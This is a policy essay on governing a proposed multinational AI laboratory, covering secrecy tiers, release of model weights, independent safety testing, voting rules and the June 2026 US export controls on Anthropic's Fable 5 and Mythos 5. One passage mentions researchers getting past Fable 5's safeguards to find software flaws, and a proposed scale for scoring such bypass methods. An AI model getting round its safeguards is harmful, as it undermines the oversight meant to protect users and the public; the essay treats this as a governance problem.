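CFG would divide programmes into two security levels. Lower-level programmes could usually spread across universities and companies in many countries and publish freely. Upper-level programmes, such as work on AI hacking, would almost always keep their staff together in a secure building, with very little outside collaboration. Only full members would have access to the most sensitive models.

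This is a sensible compromise, but it gives up some of the openness that made CERN attractive. Amaldi wanted a laboratory without military secrecy, and many academics still build careers on papers that others can read and challenge. If the most important work moves to the upper level, the laboratory will have to recruit people who are willing to keep their work secret.

The laboratory's leaders would assign each programme a secrecy level, so they could hide an embarrassing result by declaring it sensitive. CFG says concealing information without a clear security reason should be grounds for ending a programme, but that rule applies to programme directors and does little to restrain the leaders above them. An outside board could approve each decision to classify and set a date for reviewing it. The laboratory could also publish the number of programmes at each level, which would show any drift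 towards secrecy without disclosing classified information.

Separate rules would apply to finished models. The laboratory would publish the weights of models that posed little danger. If publishing was too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers query the models on its own machines.

Licensing, the middle option, looks like the weakest because several companies would hold copies of a model that the laboratory had judged too dangerous to publish. CFG likes licensing because the laboratory could stay focused on research while companies dealt with customers. The laboratory could get much the same benefit by running the model itself and letting those companies build products that use it, if it were willing to hire the engineers.

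### When the builder judges its own work

Managers who have spent two years and several billion euros on a model will want to use it. If they also decide whether it is safe, they have a strong reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably. Even honest managers can bias the assessment by repeating only the tests that give bad results.

The United States had this problem with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of safety.

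To prevent the conflict, CFG proposes two boards of outside experts, neither of which would answer to the executive director. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's strategic decisions and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to enlarge a programme or release a model.

The separation is incomplete, though. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help managers write the safety rules and then audit the managers' compliance, so it would be slow to notice that a rule it had helped to write was too weak. It would share responsibility for daily compliance with the director of security, whom the executive director could dismiss. The board could only advise, and the final decision would rest with politicians whose governments had paid for the model and might be waiting to use it.

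| Arrangement | Who controls the testers' jobs and money | Can the testers stop a release? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team inside the laboratory | The laboratory's director | Only if the director agrees | Testers may fear for their careers |
| Expert board, as in CFG's design | The member governments | No | It helps write the rules it audits |
| Separate testing body with power to refuse approval | A fund the laboratory cannot cut | Yes | It may lack access or become too cautious |
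| Two separate testing bodies | Two independent funds | Yes, if either may refuse | Higher cost, and more people handling dangerous models |

There is a good argument for having a laboratory's own staff do some of the testing. The people who train a model know where it is likely to fail, and they can test it every day while it is still changing. An outsider who arrives at the end may miss a problem that was obvious halfway through. A separate body could still decide whether the next stage begins, using all of the staff's results and its own tests.

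One percent of CFG's proposed budget would give that body about €105 million a year, which is probably enough for a serious testing programme. The founding agreement should fix this amount for several years, because a body that had to ask the laboratory's board for money every year would not be very independent of it. The testers should also come from more than one country and publish their reasons when they refuse approval. Otherwise members will suspect them of protecting a rival laboratory or company.

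If there were two testing bodies, they could work separately, as CERN's two detector teams did, and compare results only after both had finished.

### Eighteen days in June

The treatment of foreigners became an urgent question on 12 June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls, effective immediately, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

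Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports. The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also says government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

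Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington's answer was "zero chance". Britain got no special treatment, even though it is a close ally and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. European and Canadian leaders were also alarmed, according to Martindale (2026) in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

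The dispute eased in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Anthropic first restored access to a set of American organisations. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the preview of its own new model to government-approved partners. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, but the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring them back, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

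Such an order would disrupt a multinational laboratory much more than it disrupts a company. Under American rules, letting a foreign colleague use a controlled model can count as a "deemed export" even if nothing leaves the building. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that this can apply to employees, contractors and automated systems that pass requests to the model. If a laboratory had 3,000 staff and a fifth of them came from the host country, an order like the one in June would lock out the other 2,400, and CERN could not have operated under such a restriction.

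The episode also shows why the power to stop a model needs written limits. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process based on technical facts. It has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on how much extra ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A joint laboratory could adopt a similar scale and agree which scores justify a suspension. Members would still argue over scores, but they would be applying the same criteria.

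### What smaller members would need

A small country that gave up frontier training to join an exclusive laboratory would have no fallback if the host government cut off its access, so it could not safely rely on friendly relations alone.

The founding treaty should stop the host from treating members' citizens as foreigners. Switzerland and France have accepted comparable limits for CERN, where their police may not enter the premises without CERN's consent. The treaty would also have to bind the countries that supply the chips, since they could otherwise refuse to sell replacements.

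A host country's promise to maintain access is more credible if breaking it would achieve little. If a second member country had its own chips and a working copy of the model, the host could not end everyone's access by switching off one site. But the extra copy would give thieves another target, so protecting small members conflicts with protecting the weights. Dividing the key to a stored copy among several members reduces that risk, but someone still needs enough chips to run the model after unlocking it.

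Small members should also insist on a minimum share of computing time and on receiving the same version of the model as large members, at the same time. Otherwise, the host could comply with the treaty by giving them an older model.

The laboratory would still need emergency suspensions, since it might discover a serious flaw. A fair suspension would apply to every member equally and end after, for example, 14 days unless a large majority renewed it. Because the host's own users would lose access too, the host would have a reason to end the suspension quickly. In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign customers, and their complaints may have helped to shorten the ban. With better identity checks, a future order could cut off only foreigners, which would provoke much less political opposition.

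Two rules in CFG's blueprint should worry a small country. The other members would have to approve its representative by a supermajority, so they could reject someone they found difficult. They could also expel a member for deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission, and the majority is likely to see persistent "no" votes as obstruction. CFG is right that international bodies need a way to deal with members who leak technology. But an independent court or arbitrator should decide whether a member has broken the rules, and the treaty should state that voting against a proposal never counts as obstruction.

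### One decision under two voting rules

A hypothetical laboratory has eight members. The three largest pay 30, 20 and 15 percent of the budget, two medium-sized members pay 10 percent each, and three small ones pay 5 percent each. The laboratory is ready to train a much stronger model, but its testers have found a possible problem and want six more months to investigate. The three largest members want to start now because they fear a rival abroad, while the other five want to wait.

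| Voting rule | Support for starting now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | 3 of 8 | The laboratory waits |
| Votes by contribution, simple majority | 65% | Training starts |
| Half equal, half by contribution, simple majority | 51.25% | Training starts |
| Any of these, with two-thirds needed to start | 37.5% to 65% | The laboratory waits |
| Any of these, with two-thirds needed to delay | 37.5% to 65% | Training starts |

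With simple majorities, the outcome depends on whether votes are equal or weighted. With a two-thirds requirement, neither side can win under any of the voting rules, so the outcome depends entirely on what happens when members fail to agree. Negotiators are likely to spend months on the size of each country's vote, but for a dangerous decision this default may matter more. A cautious laboratory would require a two-thirds vote to start dangerous work, so that the work does not begin if members fail to agree.

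The weighting would still affect how many countries must switch sides to change the result. If votes were weighted by contribution, the three largest members would need only one small country to join them, which would give them 70 percent. They could probably win one over by offering it a data centre. If each country had an equal vote, they would need three more countries. Under a double requirement, such as two-thirds of contributions and a majority of members, they would need two.

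Equal votes also have a drawback, because members that pay 65 percent of the budget could be outvoted by members that pay 35 percent. With a budget like the one CFG proposes, the outvoted members would be paying about €6.8 billion a year. Germany can accept having one vote at CERN because losing an argument about a detector does it little harm. A large country that lost an argument about frontier AI might withdraw its funding and train the model at home, unless the treaty prevented it from buying the chips.
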